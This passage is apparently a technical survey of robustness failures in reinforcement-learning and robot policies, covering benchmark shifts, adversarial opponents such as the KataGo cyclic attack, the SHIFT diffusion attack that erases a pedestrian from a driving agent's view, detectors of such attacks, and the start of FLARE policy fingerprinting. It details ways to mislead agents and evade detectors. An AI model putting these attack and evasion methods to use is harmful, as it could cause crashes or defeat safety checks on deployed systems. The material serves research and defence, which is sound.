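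Higher scores in unfamiliar conditions can also reflect greater overall skill. According to *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an earlier study, RL4VLA, found average success rates of about 75% in unfamiliar conditions after reinforcement learning and 55% after supervised fine-tuning. In familiar conditions the rates were 94% and 78%, so reinforcement learning already had a 16-point advantage there, compared with 20 points in unfamiliar conditions.

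*What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) reports a test in which two objects swapped places, so that the arm had to approach from another direction or do the steps in a different order. The base policy and a version trained further by reinforcement learning both had a 0% success rate on all five tasks.

### Changed cameras, lighting and layouts

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten vision-language-action models on a wider range of changes. They took LIBERO, an existing set of simulated tabletop tasks, and varied one aspect of the scene or instruction at a time. The resulting benchmark has 10,030 tasks. The table gives success rates in percent for five of the models in their initial analysis.

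| Model | Normal | Camera | Robot's starting pose | Lighting | Background | Image noise | Object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
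| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 58.3 | 36.7 | 87.9 | 90.4 | 73.8 | 76.5 |

RIPT-VLA was trained further with reinforcement learning, yet it scored within three points of the supervised OpenVLA-OFT under every change in the table. Reinforcement learning evidently doesn't make a policy robust by itself. It may help only when the training includes enough variety, but Fei and colleagues did not test this.

A camera on the robot's wrist helps a lot because it moves with the gripper, giving a familiar close-up even when the main camera has moved. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera's image, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43% to 67% of trials.

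Adding irrelevant objects hardly affected five of the models, including π0 and RIPT-VLA, but moving the target object caused a large drop in performance. Fei and colleagues infer that the models had partly memorized where the target would be. In Overcooked, adding a few objects was enough to disable the agents. The robot models may have coped better with added objects because their training scenes had more varied clutter, but the tasks and networks differ too much to be sure.

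Some of the changes that Fei and colleagues describe as modest are large. The main camera can move up to twice as far from the scene, or rotate around it by 15° to 75°. A policy that fails after such a move is less fragile than an Atari policy that fails after a one-pixel shift.

*RoboCasa-Shift* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) tested smaller changes on GR00T N1.5, a model that succeeded in 74% of trials on four simulated household tasks. Turning the main camera by up to 10° lowered success by 14 points, though the wrist camera's unchanged view probably limited the drop. Dimming the lights to 40% of normal lowered success by 2.5 points. Blur was far more harmful, cutting success to 55% at the mildest setting, 23% at the next and zero at the strongest. The Atari results therefore don't carry over to every natural change, but blur can ruin both Atari and robot policies.

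All of these benchmark results come from simulators. *Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026), which introduces another benchmark, repeated five tasks on a real arm under seven conditions. The simulated success rates predicted the real ones only roughly. As shares of the normal success rate, the simulated and real results differed by 12.3 percentage points on average.

### Varied training and differences between models

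Training on varied scenes repairs some of these weaknesses. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful recordings from altered scenes. Its success rate on the final benchmark rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with changed cameras, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with changed starting poses. *What to Ignore, What to React* (2026) shows that such training can stop working outside the range it covers. A policy fine-tuned by PPO with camera rotations of up to 20° succeeded in 71% of trials within that range, but only 21% at 28°. Extra training objectives, including one that rewards consistent behaviour across views of the same scene, raised the success rate at 28° to 33%.

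Newer models do much better on LIBERO-Plus. According to *From Pixels to Actions* (2026), NEO-VLA succeeds in 89.7% of all tasks and 94.5% of those with changed cameras, though it still struggles with unfamiliar spatial arrangements. The model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) loses less than two points under changes of lighting, background or image noise, but succeeds in only 9.8% of tasks with a changed camera. Two capable models can therefore have very different weaknesses, but these two differ in design, so the contrast doesn't show that separately trained copies of one design would differ as well.

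Success rates can also hide differences in behaviour. Wang and colleagues ran each trial twice, with the same scene, starting state and random seed, and changed only one factor. Turning the camera by up to 2° changed the outcome in 8 of the 80 pairs, but the success rate stayed the same because four successes became failures and four failures became successes. Some of these trials may have been so close to either outcome that any small disturbance would have changed the result. If the changes were specific to the policy, the pattern of affected trials could reveal more about its identity than the average does. Wang and colleagues could not compare patterns between policies, because the two other models they tried succeeded in only one and two of 40 normal trials.

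## Opponents whose legal moves defeat a trained policy

Unlike an object on a kitchen counter, an opponent moves and can respond to what a policy does. The policy also observes the opponent's body or pieces, so the opponent can mislead the policy by choosing where to stand or play, without touching its sensors. Researchers have trained opponents that beat strong policies in simulated sports and in the board game Go, although these opponents play badly by ordinary standards.

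### Simulated humanoids

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues set simulated humanoid robots against each other in *Adversarial Policies* (2019). In a game called You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Each robot's policy receives the positions, velocities and contact forces of its own joints, and the positions of the other robot's joints. The runner's policy came from an earlier project, which had trained pairs of robots against older versions of each other for at least 680 million time steps.

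Gleave and colleagues froze the runner's policy and trained a new blocker to beat it. They call such an opponent an adversarial policy and the policy under attack the victim. A frozen victim is effectively part of the blocker's environment:

$$T_\alpha(s,a_\alpha)=T(s,a_\alpha,a_\nu),\qquad a_\nu\sim\pi_\nu(\cdot\mid s)$$

T gives the probability of each next state when the blocker takes action a_α and the victim takes action a_ν in state s. Because the victim's actions come from a fixed policy π_ν, the attacker faces an ordinary Markov decision process and can use PPO. The new blocker trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training, and had no access to the victim's weights.

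The normal blocker won 47% of episodes, while the adversarial blocker won 86% without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over even though the two never touched.

Gleave and colleagues tested whether the runner was reacting to the sight of its opponent by replacing the blocker's joint positions in the runner's input with fixed values from a typical start. The runner then won 99% of episodes against the same adversarial blocker. Hiding the normal blocker in this way made the runner worse, raising the blocker's win rate from 47% to 78%. The runner evidently used information about its opponent that helps in normal play but that the adversarial blocker could exploit.

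An unfamiliar opponent was not enough to cause this failure, since blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of the time. In a penalty shootout, however, such opponents won 30% to 50% of episodes, so distribution shift alone may explain some of the policy's losses there.

The attack was also weaker in sumo wrestling, where a robot that falls over loses. The adversarial policy learned to kneel, which made one victim fall in 88% of bouts, but against two others it did worse than ordinary opponents. It did even worse when the wrestlers had four legs. Gleave and colleagues suggest this is because the opponent's position then makes up fewer of the victim's inputs, 15 numbers instead of 24. Four-legged robots may also be harder to topple.

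Training the runner further against the adversarial blocker cut the blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. When the team repeated the attack on the retrained runner, new blockers won at least as often as the first had. But they won by lying in the runner's way and tripping it, which is closer to ordinary blocking than to misleading the runner through its observations.

### The cyclic attack on KataGo

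The humanoids were not especially skilled, so more capable policies might have been less vulnerable. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 × 19 points. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures an opponent's group by filling its last liberty.

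KataGo's neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning. A tree search then explores possible continuations, and the number of visits measures how much it searches before each move. Wang and colleagues trained their attacker in games against a frozen KataGo. The attacker also searches ahead, using KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It must be able to run that network, but it has no access to its weights.

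The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game. A hard-coded rule about passing stopped this attack completely. Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the patched program, which exposed a much deeper weakness in how KataGo evaluates groups of stones that form a closed ring.

Suppose 14 black stones form a rectangular ring, five points wide and four high, on a small board. The ring encloses two rows of three points. White has stones on all of these points except the middle one in the upper row. White also occupies every point that touches the ring from outside. The ring's only liberty is therefore the empty point inside it. If it is Black's turn, Black can play there, capture the five white stones and gain enough room to survive. If Black plays elsewhere, White fills the point and captures all 14 stones.

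People can count liberties to see when a ring of stones is close to capture. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suspects that the network passes information about liberties from stone to stone, and that in a ring this information may go round more than once. The network would then count the same liberty several times and rate a nearly captured group as very safe.

Wang and colleagues tested the role of the ring by comparing positions that differed by only a stone or two. The change broke the ring but didn't affect the best move or the safety of any group. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently, so the ring seems to cause the error. This doesn't confirm Wu's explanation of how the error arises.

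In the cyclic attack, the attacker places a small group, lets KataGo surround it, and then slowly surrounds KataGo's ring. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The table shows the results against KataGo without the passing rule. The attacker always used 600 visits per move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
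|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

More search helps KataGo, but in five positions from games it lost, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits. For comparison, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players with 4,096 visits, and ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

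The attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, yet amateurs beat the attacker, and it ranked at the level of a novice on a public Go server. Training it took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

People can also use the strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from records of the attacker's games and played it without computer help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program on the server, and even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. The attack therefore doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves calculated from KataGo's network.

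### Transfer to other Go programs

Wang and colleagues also ran their attacker, unchanged, against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, two superhuman programs that other teams had trained separately. Tseng, McLean and colleagues later tried it on a program they had trained from scratch (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). Their program used a vision transformer, which processes the board as a set of patches. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board.

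| Program | Program's visits per move | Win rate of the unchanged attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero | up to 40,000 | 6.1% (8 of 132 games) |
| ELF OpenGo | 80,000 | 3.5% (5 of 142 games) |
| Vision transformer | 512 | 2.5% |

These rates are low, but a novice-level player would normally have no chance against such programs. The rates probably also understate how much of the weakness the programs share, because the attacker still used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's replies. People, who can adapt during a game, have beaten Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt with cyclic attacks. Tseng and colleagues report that Golaxy is also vulnerable.

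After further training against the vision transformer, the attacker won 78% of games even when the transformer used 65,536 visits, a setting at which Tseng and colleagues estimate it is superhuman. The convolutional design therefore cannot be the only cause of the weakness. They consider self-play a likely cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never need to learn to judge rings. They also found that the transformer became more vulnerable as training made it stronger.

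The programs therefore share a general weakness, but the most effective way to exploit it differs between them, and even between versions of KataGo. After Wang and colleagues adapted their attacker to a KataGo network from May 2023, it won 47% of games against that network with 4,096 visits. Against a differently designed KataGo network that had learned from the same games, it won only 12.75%. Its win rate against the original 2022 network fell from 97.3% to 55.8%. Vulnerability to cyclic attacks is therefore of limited use for identifying a program, because the programs share the general weakness and retraining may remove the vulnerability to a particular form of attack.

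### Defences since 2022

From December 2022, Wu started a small share of KataGo's training games, at first 0.08%, from positions with rings. By May 2023 the original attacker had almost stopped winning, but it regained much of its success after further training. Tseng and colleagues then attacked later versions of KataGo. They also tried their own defence, nine rounds of training KataGo against the latest attacker and then training a new attacker against the updated KataGo.

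| KataGo version | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic | 4,096 | 59% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic | 65,536 | 42% |

In the "gift" attack, which doesn't involve rings, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture because a rule forbids repeating an earlier board position. It makes this mistake although its network receives an input that marks the moves this rule forbids.

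Each defence worked well against the attacks used to train it. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. But small changes to the shape of the ring beat the defender again, whereas a person who knows how to answer one cyclic attack can answer almost all of them. The defences did make attacks harder. One new attacker won 81% of games against the nine-round version at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a much larger variety of attacks, or replacing self-play with methods designed to find such strategies automatically.

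### Neutral agents

An agent can also defeat a policy without playing against it. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained bystanders to do this in the strategy game StarCraft II and in a driving simulator. The StarCraft bystanders can't directly harm the victim policy's units, which fight an army controlled by the game. In the driving tasks, the bystanders are other vehicles.

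A bystander has no score to win, and the attacker may not know how the victim's reward works. Peng and colleagues therefore reward bystanders when the victim fails, for example by taking damage or running out of time. Each bystander sees only part of the scene, so a network with a memory estimates how much each step contributed to the failure. Its training loss is

$$\mathcal L=\Big(R-\sum_{t=1}^{l}M(o_t)\Big)^2$$

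where R is the reward for the outcome of an episode of l steps, and M(o_t) is the network's estimate for step t from the bystanders' observations. Training pushes the estimates to add up to R, so the bystanders get feedback at every step although the true result arrives only at the end.

| Task | Victim's success rate, no attack | With trained bystanders |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft: one soldier against one | 100% | 4% |
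| StarCraft: one large unit against 30 small ones | 100% | 10% |
| StarCraft: eight soldiers against eight | 95% | 8% |
| StarCraft: mixed armies of ten | 96% | 0% |
| Highway | 100% | 12% |
| Intersection | 72% | 28% |

The StarCraft victims had trained among bystanders that moved at random, so extra units alone should not have confused them. But the results don't show that the trained bystanders work by misleading the victim. They might just get in its way, especially at the intersection, where three of them surround a single victim's route. Peng and colleagues did not test this by hiding the bystanders from the victim, as Gleave and colleagues had done with the blocker.

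In one StarCraft task, retraining the victim raised its success rate under attack from 0% to 80% but lowered its success rate without an attack from 95% to 35%. Peng and colleagues left to future work whether the same bystanders would also defeat separately trained victims.

### Are these failures natural?

Legal moves count as natural changes even when an opponent has searched for them. Pelrine's games are the clearest example, because Pelrine had no access to the network while playing against it. Gleave and colleagues likewise describe the observations their blocker creates as natural.

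The objection is that training selected these moves because they defeat a particular victim. The automated Go attacker consults KataGo's network before each move. Without such a search, people might never have found the cyclic weakness. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it, yet Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited it earlier.

The two points are compatible if "natural" describes which situations can occur, not how often they do. In the cooking game, randomly placed objects did nearly as much damage as deliberately placed ones, so accidents could plausibly cause the same failures. But random blockers almost never beat the runner, and large rings are rare in normal Go. An 86% or 97% win rate therefore shows how badly a policy can fail against an opponent that has learned its weakness, but is almost no evidence of how often it would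 fail against ordinary opponents. That frequency can also change once the weakness is public. After the cyclic attack became known, Go players online found new ring positions that fooled KataGo, and Wu added them to its training.

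## Generated images that mislead agents and their defences

The adversarial blocker and the Go attacker influenced what a policy observed by making real moves. An attacker who controls the camera feed can instead show the policy a scene that isn't there. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, published in November 2025, Sun, Liu and colleagues generate such scenes with a diffusion model. Their attack, SHIFT, defeats defences that work well against small perturbations, including DMBP, which had restored tilted and blurred Pong frames.

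The main example of SHIFT is a car approaching a crosswalk with a pedestrian ahead. One version of SHIFT erases the pedestrian from the picture, and the other shows the car already past the crosswalk. In both cases the car drives on instead of braking and hits the pedestrian.

### What makes a false picture convincing

Sun, Liu and colleagues start from the set S* of valid states, which are all the pictures the environment could produce under some policy. A picture ŝ is realistic if it is close enough to a valid one:

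$$\min_{v\in S^*}\lVert \hat s-v\rVert_2\le\delta_1$$

A clean picture of an empty crosswalk passes this test even when somebody is really standing there.

A picture is semantics-changing if the valid state nearest to it is not the true state. The empty crosswalk qualifies, but faint noise over the pedestrian does not. A picture is history-aligned if its nearest valid state could follow the last k pictures the agent received. A pedestrian who is in the middle of the road in one frame and gone in the next breaks this condition. Finally, the pictures are trajectory-faithful if they have stayed close to the true ones:

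$$\sum_{i=t-k}^{t-1}\lVert o_i-s_i\rVert_2\le\delta_2$$

where o is the picture the agent received at each step and s is the true one.

The definition of a semantic change is loose because it covers any difference between valid states. In Pong, a change in the ball's position and a change in the displayed score would both qualify, though only the ball's position affects the best action.

### SHIFT-O and SHIFT-I

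In SHIFT, the attacker first trains a diffusion model on ordinary play to generate the next frame from the last four frames and actions. Without steering, the model produces roughly the true next frame. During an attack, SHIFT steers the model towards an image ŝ that makes Q(s, π(ŝ)) low, where s is the true state, so that the policy picks an action that is bad in the real scene. The Carlini–Wagner attack only tries to make the policy pick a different action.

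SHIFT also steers the model towards pictures that an autoencoder can reproduce. An autoencoder is a network that compresses a picture and rebuilds it. One trained only on ordinary frames rebuilds unusual ones poorly, so its reconstruction error is a rough measure of realism.

SHIFT-O bases each false frame on the true history, so the frame resembles the real scene except for some detail, such as a missing pedestrian or an extra car. SHIFT-I bases each false frame on the frames the agent has already received, so the agent sees an imaginary sequence of events that diverges from the real one.

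The attacker must know the policy, its Q-values and its defences, see the true state, and replace frames before they reach the agent. Sun, Liu and colleagues call SHIFT "policy-agnostic", but this only means that the same diffusion model works against different policies in one environment. Each false frame took about 0.2 seconds to generate. They consider this fast enough for real-time use, but an Atari agent that acts 15 times a second would need a frame every 0.07 seconds.

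SHIFT is not a natural change, because it generates its images to mislead a particular policy. But some faults could have a similar effect, such as a frozen camera that keeps showing a realistic but outdated scene. Sun, Liu and colleagues did not test such faults.

### Defences that clean up observations

DMBP uses the history of observations to estimate the true state. Yang and Xu (2024), in *DMBP*, designed it for simulated robots, whose observations are lists of numbers such as joint positions. At each step it computes

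$$\hat s_t=D(\tilde s_t,\;a_{t-1},\;\hat s_1,\dots,\hat s_{t-1})$$

where s̃ is the disturbed observation, a the last action, and the earlier ŝ values are DMBP's own previous estimates. D is a diffusion model that removes noise in several small steps. Because a mistake in one estimate affects all the later ones, Yang and Xu train the model over several consecutive steps, making it rely on its own estimates as it will have to in use.

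In one test with a hopping robot, random noise cut a policy's score from 95.7 to 25.9, and DMBP brought it back to 85.9. When an attacker instead tried 20 perturbations at each step and chose the one that changed the action most, DMBP helped less, raising the score from 9.9 to 38.3.

DMBP works best on familiar kinds of disturbance. According to *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025), it relies on true initial states, and its user has to set the number of denoising steps by hand for each type and level of noise.

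Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, introduced another defence, DP-DQN, which cleans each frame without using the history. It generates a set M of possible clean versions of the frame and chooses the action

$$a=\arg\max_a\min_{m\in M}Q(m,a)$$

The policy selects the action with the best worst-case outcome. For example, if the clean versions of a Pong frame put the ball at slightly different heights, the policy selects a move that is acceptable for all of them.

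Sun and Zheng tested DP-DQN in Pong against an attacker that was trained by reinforcement learning and could change each pixel by up to 15/255. DP-DQN scored 19.3, while SA-DQN, the adversarially trained policy, scored −20. DP-DQN's robustness came mostly from its diffusion model, which scored 18.8 with an ordinary policy, while the cautious choice of action scored −21 without the diffusion model.

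Cleaning works because noisy frames almost never match a picture the game can produce, so the diffusion model can move them towards a valid one. A SHIFT frame already looks valid, which leaves little to clean. Sun and Zheng anticipated this, writing that combining history with diffusion would be necessary only against a stronger attacker, such as one that changed both the pixels and the meaning of a frame.

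### Scores under attack

Sun, Liu and colleagues tested SHIFT in four Atari games, the shooting game Doom and AirSim, a driving simulator. The table gives average scores with SHIFT attacking at every step. Each pair lists the score under SHIFT-O first, then SHIFT-I. The "no attack" column gives scores for a standard policy.

| Environment | No attack | Standard policy | SA-DQN | DP-DQN | DMBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
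| Pong | 21 | −21 / −21 | −21 / −20.8 | −20.6 / −21 | −14 / −20.6 |
| Freeway | 34.1 | 1.2 / 12.2 | 19.4 / 19.4 | 21.8 / 10.6 | 22 / 19.2 |
| BankHeist | 680 | 0 / 0 | 3 / 0 | 15 / 0 | 20 / 0 |
| RoadRunner | 13,500 | 0 / 0 | 480 / 0 | 220 / 0 | 240 / 0 |
| Doom | 75.4 | −354 / −318 | −375 / −337 | −116.4 / −303 | −184.8 / −302 |
| AirSim | 40.3 | 9.8 / 6.2 | 5.4 / 3.7 | 18.8 / 4.8 | 20.8 / 6.2 |

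No defence preserved normal play. In Freeway, the agent with DMBP kept more than half of the normal score, but it did only about as well as if it had ignored the screen. Sun and Zheng note that an agent that always moves forward scores about 21 in that game.

When SHIFT-O attacked only the quarter of steps where the choice of action mattered most, DMBP coped much better in some environments. It scored 65.4 in Doom and 31 in Freeway, but only −9.8 in Pong. SHIFT-I remained about as harmful as before, because it replaces every frame even when it steers only a quarter of them. In Freeway, steering fewer frames even lowered DMBP's score, from 19.2 to 14.6. Much of SHIFT-I's damage may therefore come from the agent not seeing the real game. Testing SHIFT-I without steering would show how much.

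The agents in these tests may also have been easier to mislead than typical Atari agents because they received one frame at a time instead of the usual four. A single false frame therefore replaced an undefended policy's entire input. With four frames, three true ones might contradict it.

### Are the false frames hard to notice?

Sun, Liu and colleagues measured how visible several attacks on DP-DQN were in Freeway. "Actions changed" is the share of steps on which the altered frame led to a different action than the true frame would have. "Movement" is the Wasserstein distance between consecutive frames, which measures how far brightness has to move across the picture to turn one frame into the next. SSIM measures structural similarity to the true frame and is 1 for identical pictures. LPIPS is a distance, so lower values mean greater similarity. The 1/255 and 15/255 attacks follow the policy's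 gradients and change each pixel by at most those amounts.

| Change | Score | Actions changed | Reconstruction error | Movement (× 10⁻³) | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack, 1/255 | 30.0 | 3.5% | 3.45 | 0.81 | 0.997 | 0.002 |
| Gradient attack, 15/255 | 29.0 | 3.2% | 4.36 | 1.63 | 0.746 | 0.167 |
| Rotation by 1° | 27.2 | 26.9% | 6.41 | 0.80 | 0.824 | 0.035 |
| Shift by one pixel | 26.8 | 22.1% | 9.32 | 0.80 | 0.605 | 0.074 |
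| SHIFT-O | 21.8 | 22.8% | 1.02 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| SHIFT-I | 10.6 | 51.4% | 1.05 | 0.84 | 0.990 | 0.018 |

SHIFT had the lowest reconstruction error, but the comparison favours it because the autoencoder that measured the error also guided the attack. Frames altered by at most 1/255 per pixel are almost identical to the true ones and had an error of 3.45, so true frames probably have errors of about that size. If so, SHIFT's frames are easier to reconstruct than real ones. A detector that looked only for high errors would miss them, but one that also flagged unusually low errors might catch them.

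SHIFT-O's excellent SSIM and LPIPS values show only that most of the picture is right, since both measures are averages and change little when a pedestrian is missing. The movement measure doesn't show whether an event is possible, since a car moving backwards can cover the same distance as one moving forwards.

### Simple changes against the same defences

Sun, Liu and colleagues argue that Korkmaz's simple changes to the screen are weaker because either diffusion-based defences remove them or people can see them. DMBP's high Pong scores under these changes, given earlier, support the claim that such defences remove them.

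In Freeway, however, DMBP raised the score by only about one point under rotation and shifting. In the table above, rotating or shifting the screen changed DP-DQN's action on about a quarter of steps, as often as SHIFT-O did. The defence had not fully removed the rotation or shift, although most of the different actions lost few points.

Changes in a policy's actions could be more useful for identifying it than drops in its score. If a thief put a denoiser in front of a stolen policy, the denoiser might not hide how the policy reacts to a tilted screen. But some of the changed actions may come from the denoiser's own errors, and those would reveal nothing about the policy.

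The claim about visibility concerns larger changes, such as the 3° rotation in Pong. Sun, Liu and colleagues show examples with an obvious tilt, but they did not test whether people notice it during play. In Freeway, all four simple changes had reconstruction errors of at least 5.8, so an anomaly detector might catch them, including brightness changes that hardly affect the shapes on the screen.

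### Detectors

A detector can raise an alarm without recovering the true frame. Sun, Liu and colleagues tried two that monitor movement between frames. One raises an alarm after three consecutive frames with far more movement than normal, and the other does so when the sum of smaller deviations passes a limit. Both caught every attack of 15/255 but missed SHIFT, the 1° rotation and the one-pixel shift. A constant tilt is hard for such detectors to catch because it barely affects the movement between frames.

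Sun, Liu and colleagues also tried DIRE, a method for recognizing images made by diffusion models. It adds noise to a picture and uses a diffusion model to restore it, which usually works better for generated pictures than for real ones. In Pong, DIRE flagged 97.6% of ordinary generated frames but only 3.2% of SHIFT-O frames and 3.6% of SHIFT-I frames. They suspect that steering pushes the frames away from the model's usual output. They trained the detector only on real and ordinary generated frames, so training it on SHIFT frames might make it more effective.

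Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions*, took a different approach and examined the policy's loss around each frame. Let J be the negative logarithm of the probability the policy gives to its preferred action. The detector takes a small step η based on the gradient and measures how far J departs from a straight-line prediction:

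$$\mathcal L(s)=J(s+\eta)-\big[J(s)+\nabla_s J(s)\cdot\eta\big]$$

If J is approximately quadratic near s, this difference measures its curvature in the direction of η.

An attacker searches for a nearby frame where the loss for some wrong action is low. If the search ends at a local minimum of that loss plus a penalty for distance from the true frame, the loss can't curve sharply downwards there, because a further step would then have improved the result. Ordinary frames don't come from such a search, and 𝓛 is usually well below zero for them. The detector records the mean and standard deviation of 𝓛 during normal play and flags frames whose 𝓛 is too far from the mean.

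The detector caught at least 99.4% of fast-gradient perturbations in each of seven Atari games when its threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary frames. For the Carlini–Wagner attack, detection ranged from 71.3% to 98.8%. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen then designed an attack that also kept 𝓛 low while losing at most 10% of its effect on the policy. The detector caught between 38.1% and 84.9% of these perturbations. For an agent that acts 15 times a second, a 1% false-alarm rate would be a nuisance because it means a false alarm about every seven seconds.

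The theory assumes that an attacker searched for the frame, so it gives no reason to expect an alarm when the screen is tilted or shifted. A tilt might still push 𝓛 outside its normal range, but Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen tested only computed attacks. It is harder to predict whether the detector would catch SHIFT, which follows the policy's gradients but also keeps its frames close to ordinary ones. Sun, Liu and colleagues describe this detector but did not test SHIFT against it.

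### Two properties out of three

According to Sun, Liu and colleagues, every current attack has at most two of three properties: changing the meaning of the scene, fitting the history and staying close to the truth. Small perturbations and simple screen changes fit the history and stay close to the truth, but they do not change the meaning, because the ball stays in the same place relative to the paddles. SHIFT-O changes the meaning and stays close to the truth, but it does not fit the history, because its pedestrian disappears suddenly. SHIFT-I changes the meaning and fits its own invented history, but it moves far from the truth.

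They call this a "fundamental trilemma", but they offer no proof and describe a better attack as an open problem. Their definitions don't seem to rule out such an attack. Suppose an attacker starts erasing the pedestrian before the pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van. The agent never sees anybody disappear, the street without a pedestrian is a valid scene, and only a few pixels differ from the truth. This attack would have all three properties until the collision. The properties seem to conflict mainly when an attack starts after the agent has seen what the attacker wants to hide.

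A false history can defeat any detector that relies only on observations. If an attack produces sequences of observations with the same probabilities as normal play,

$$P_{\text{attack}}(o_1,\dots,o_t)=P_{\text{normal}}(o_1,\dots,o_t)$$

then the detector must raise the alarm equally often in both cases. SHIFT-I aims for something weaker, since a history-aligned frame only has to be possible. A long run of possible but unlikely events could still give the attack away. Sun, Liu and colleagues mention illusory attacks, which do match the probabilities of normal play, but say that the existing method doesn't scale to images.

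History is more useful when there is a limit on how far an attacker can change an observation. Sun and Zheng describe an agent that keeps a list of states it might be in. After each action, it works out which states it could have reached, then removes any that are further from the new observation than the limit allows. In a simple world where the agent looks for gold and avoids a bomb, many altered observations were valid states, so cleaning them would not have helped. An approximate version of this method scored 176 under a strong attack, compared with −53 for a standard policy. SHIFT has no fixed limit, so the agent can't rule out states in this way.

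An agent might also detect a false image by comparing it with its own last action. SHIFT-I ignores that action when it steers a frame, so the image may show the result of a different one, such as a car speeding up after the driver brakes. DMBP uses the last action and still failed, but Yang and Xu designed it to remove noise, not to check for such contradictions. Independent information about the real scene would be more reliable. Sun, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a single true observation can expose SHIFT-I if it arrives before the harm is done.

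Some newer robustness research deliberately excludes attacks like SHIFT. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that predict how a scene will change after each action. Its "state hallucination" attack makes such a network treat one scene as another, but it may change each pixel only slightly and must leave the depicted scene the same. They find that the best protection is training the part of the network that interprets the image to resist small perturbations. If SHIFT replaced an image of a pedestrian on a crosswalk with one of an empty crosswalk, a network trained this way could interpret the new image perfectly and still miss the pedestrian.

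## FLARE: identifying a stolen policy with a fixed image mask

The changes that make a policy fail can also help its owner recognise stolen copies. FLARE, Tekgul and Asokan's fingerprinting method, computes image masks that push a policy and its copies into the same wrong actions but have little effect on independent policies. In tests on two Atari games, it recognised every fine-tuned or pruned copy that had lost less than 40% of the possible score. It failed against adversarial training, which let a stolen Pong policy escape recognition without losing a point.

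The idea of comparing actions under a mask slightly predates FLARE. Wang's (2022) master's thesis, *Security and Ownership Verification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, supervised by Asokan, measured how often a suspect policy and the owner's policy chose the same action in masked environments. In some cases, this rate differed by up to 50% between copies and independent policies. FLARE adds a search for masks designed not to affect independent policies.

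### The thief, the owner and the judge

Tekgul and Asokan assume that the thief can retrain the stolen network in a similar environment but can't train an equally good policy from scratch. The thief also suspects that the owner can recognise copies, and so has a reason to change the policy before selling it. Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that preventing or detecting model theft appears infeasible against strong but realistic attackers. Owners can still try to deter thieves by proving ownership afterwards.

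The judge can test the suspect only from outside but has full access to the owner's policy, according to Tekgul and Asokan's conference slides.

The judge can add FLARE's fixed mask to any frame without stopping the game. A stolen image classifier could be tested on prepared pictures, but each frame a game-playing agent receives depends on its last action, so inserting a prepared frame would interrupt play. Two good policies may act differently on the same frame, so FLARE checks whether the suspect acts like the original under the mask, regardless of which action is right.

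### Computing a mask

The owner needs five independent policies with the same network design as the original, and trains them with the same algorithm. For each frame s, the owner wants a mask r that makes the following quantity large:

$$\ell(s,r)=\mathcal L\big(\pi_V(s+r),a_V(s)\big)-\mathbb 1\big[a_V(s)=a_i(s)\big]\;\mathcal L\big(\pi_i(s+r),a_i(s)\big)$$

V is the owner's policy, i is an independent policy, and a(s) is a policy's most probable action on the unmasked frame. 𝓛 is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to that action on the masked frame. The factor in front of the second term is 1 if a(s) is the same for both policies and 0 if it isn't.

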